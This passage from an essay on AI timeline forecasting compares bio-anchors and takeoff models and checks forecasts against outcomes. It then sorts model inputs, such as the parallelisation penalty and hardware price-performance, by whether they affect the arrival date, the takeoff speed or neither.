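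If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, algorithmic progress would have contributed 0.23 OOMs a year instead of 0.12. Later estimates for language models are around 0.48, so this would have corrected less than a third of the error. Alexander attributes most of the rest to the choice of task, because image classification was already easy, whereas frontier AI still had plenty of room for better algorithms. A study of harder tasks would have been more useful than further debate about whether the genome anchor should get 1% or 10% of the weight.

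*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects to giving the growth rates so much credit, because estimating the compute requirement is the hard part. It adds that Kokotajlo's main improvement to the model was to replace the anchors with his own estimate. The rerun supports this objection, since changing the requirement moved the date further than changing growth did. But it doesn't make small changes in the anchors' weights more important, because those shift the median requirement by at most about one OOM, while Crox lowered it by almost four.

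A better input improves a forecast only if the forecaster accepts the date it produces. Bias could lead someone to adjust the other inputs until the date sounds reasonable again. In a discussion of Bio Anchors on Astral Codex Ten, one reader had expected bias to make forecasts too early, because people hope to live to see advanced AI, but came to think it had made them too late. Forecasters can reduce the risk of biased adjustments by committing to the other inputs before looking at the new measurement.

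### Which forecasts were wrong

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some were his own, made for a forecasting panel in August 2025:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
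| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
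| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

People mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow, while their forecasts for the wider economy held up. But company leaders were slightly too optimistic about AI in general, and Todd's forecast that the leading companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

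Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved. A few more months of data had settled a question about growth that couldn't be settled by argument, which suggests that waiting is sometimes the easiest way to resolve a dispute.

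Other forecasters did better on short-term questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so his low figure was due to his own judgement as well as the difficulty of the question.

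Todd scored results rather than the inputs of timeline models, so his comparison can't show whether anyone was right about the parallelisation penalty or the elasticity of substitution. There is some evidence about the growth of training compute, an input that does matter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2048 at 25%, and that their predictions about this growth have already proved false. Together with Cotra's error, this suggests that the inputs most worth checking regularly are how fast spending grows and how fast algorithms improve, both of which are fairly easy to track.

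### Reasons to keep studying an insensitive input

An input that hardly affects the arrival date may still determine something more important. In Davidson's central case, running AI could take 1,000 times as much compute without delaying full automation. But the world could then run only 10 billion human-level AIs when the first one arrived, instead of 10 trillion. That difference would matter to anyone planning how to supervise them.

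Takeoff speed is another output that can matter more than the date. Davidson's personal forecast, published by Open Philanthropy, gave a 10% chance that going from 20% to 100% automation would take less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years. In Crox's central run, the effective compute of the largest models grew by about 10 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, twice as many as in the six years from 2022 to 2028. A safety team that expects such a jump has to prepare before the jump begins.

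Crox's treatment of software shows that a choice can barely affect the arrival date yet greatly change the takeoff. To make software improve threefold a year, he kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and had those inputs grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). He could instead have had them grow by 20% a year and assumed six doublings of efficiency for each doubling of inputs. The two versions should give similar arrival dates, because software improves at the same pace in both until AI does much of the research. From that point, the second version would predict a far faster takeoff.

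These are good reasons to study such inputs, but not to present the disputes as being about when AI will arrive. A planner can use the same formula with takeoff speed or the number of AIs in place of the date. If an input doesn't change any decision that depends on those outputs either, the dispute over it can still safely be left unsettled.

An input that barely changes the forecast can also reveal a fault in the model. A critic tried starting time horizons of 15 milliseconds and 4 hours in the older model behind *AI 2027* and found that the forecast barely changed. This happened because, in the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and the target is a three-year horizon, an AI that starts at 15 milliseconds reaches the target only 16 months after one that starts at 4 hours, although its starting horizon is almost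 a million times shorter. With doublings of constant length, the difference would be about nine years. One of the model's creators replied that a forecaster starting from such a low horizon would also have expected much less acceleration, but agreed that the result was probably wrong.

This kind of test is valuable and takes only a few model runs. It doesn't require anyone to find the input's true value, which is a reason to test every input over an absurdly wide range rather than fund research on all of them. The faults it finds can matter more than many inputs do. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that, with Lifland's inputs, fixing the errors and weaknesses identified by two critics moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

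The hardest objection to answer is that the ranking of inputs comes from the model whose accuracy is in question. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecasts. Hobbhahn pointed out that she had entered the falling price of computing and the growth of algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of distributions. In a formal analysis of such a model, learning either input would have no value, because the model treats both as known. Jackson and colleagues also warn that an input can be worth learning even if changing it alone has little effect.

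Widening the input ranges and comparing models with different structures both help test the ranking, although models often share assumptions. How much to trust the ranking also depends on why an input has little effect. Hardware's share of current growth in effective compute, about a seventh, follows from measured rates that hardly depend on the rest of the model. The claim that running AI won't cause a delay deserves less trust, because it depends on an estimate of the training requirement that newer work has already lowered by several orders of magnitude.

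### Sorting the inputs

On the evidence so far, the inputs fall into three groups:

| Input | For the arrival date | Reason to return to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on FLOP per dollar, if at least 10²⁵ | Can be left | – |
| Weights on neighbouring biological anchors | Can be left | – |
| Parallelisation penalty | Matters for something else | Takeoff speed |
| Substitution between tasks | Matters for something else | Takeoff speed |
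| Labour's share of research returns | Matters for something else | Whether a software explosion follows |
| Substitution between labour and computing | Matters for something else | Whether a software explosion follows, and how far it goes |
| Hardware price-performance | Would matter if conditions changed | Spending and algorithms both slow down |
| Compute to run a human-level AI | Would matter if conditions changed | Training needs much less compute than Davidson assumed |

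Conditions have already changed for the last input, so forecasters who care about the whole economy, not just AI research, should study it now.

Substitution between tasks could also move to the last group if the final research tasks prove slow to automate. AI companies could help settle its value with little effort by recording how their researchers spend their time.

For hardware, the signs to watch are the pace of algorithmic progress, the growth in spending on the largest training runs, and the share of the world's chips those runs use.
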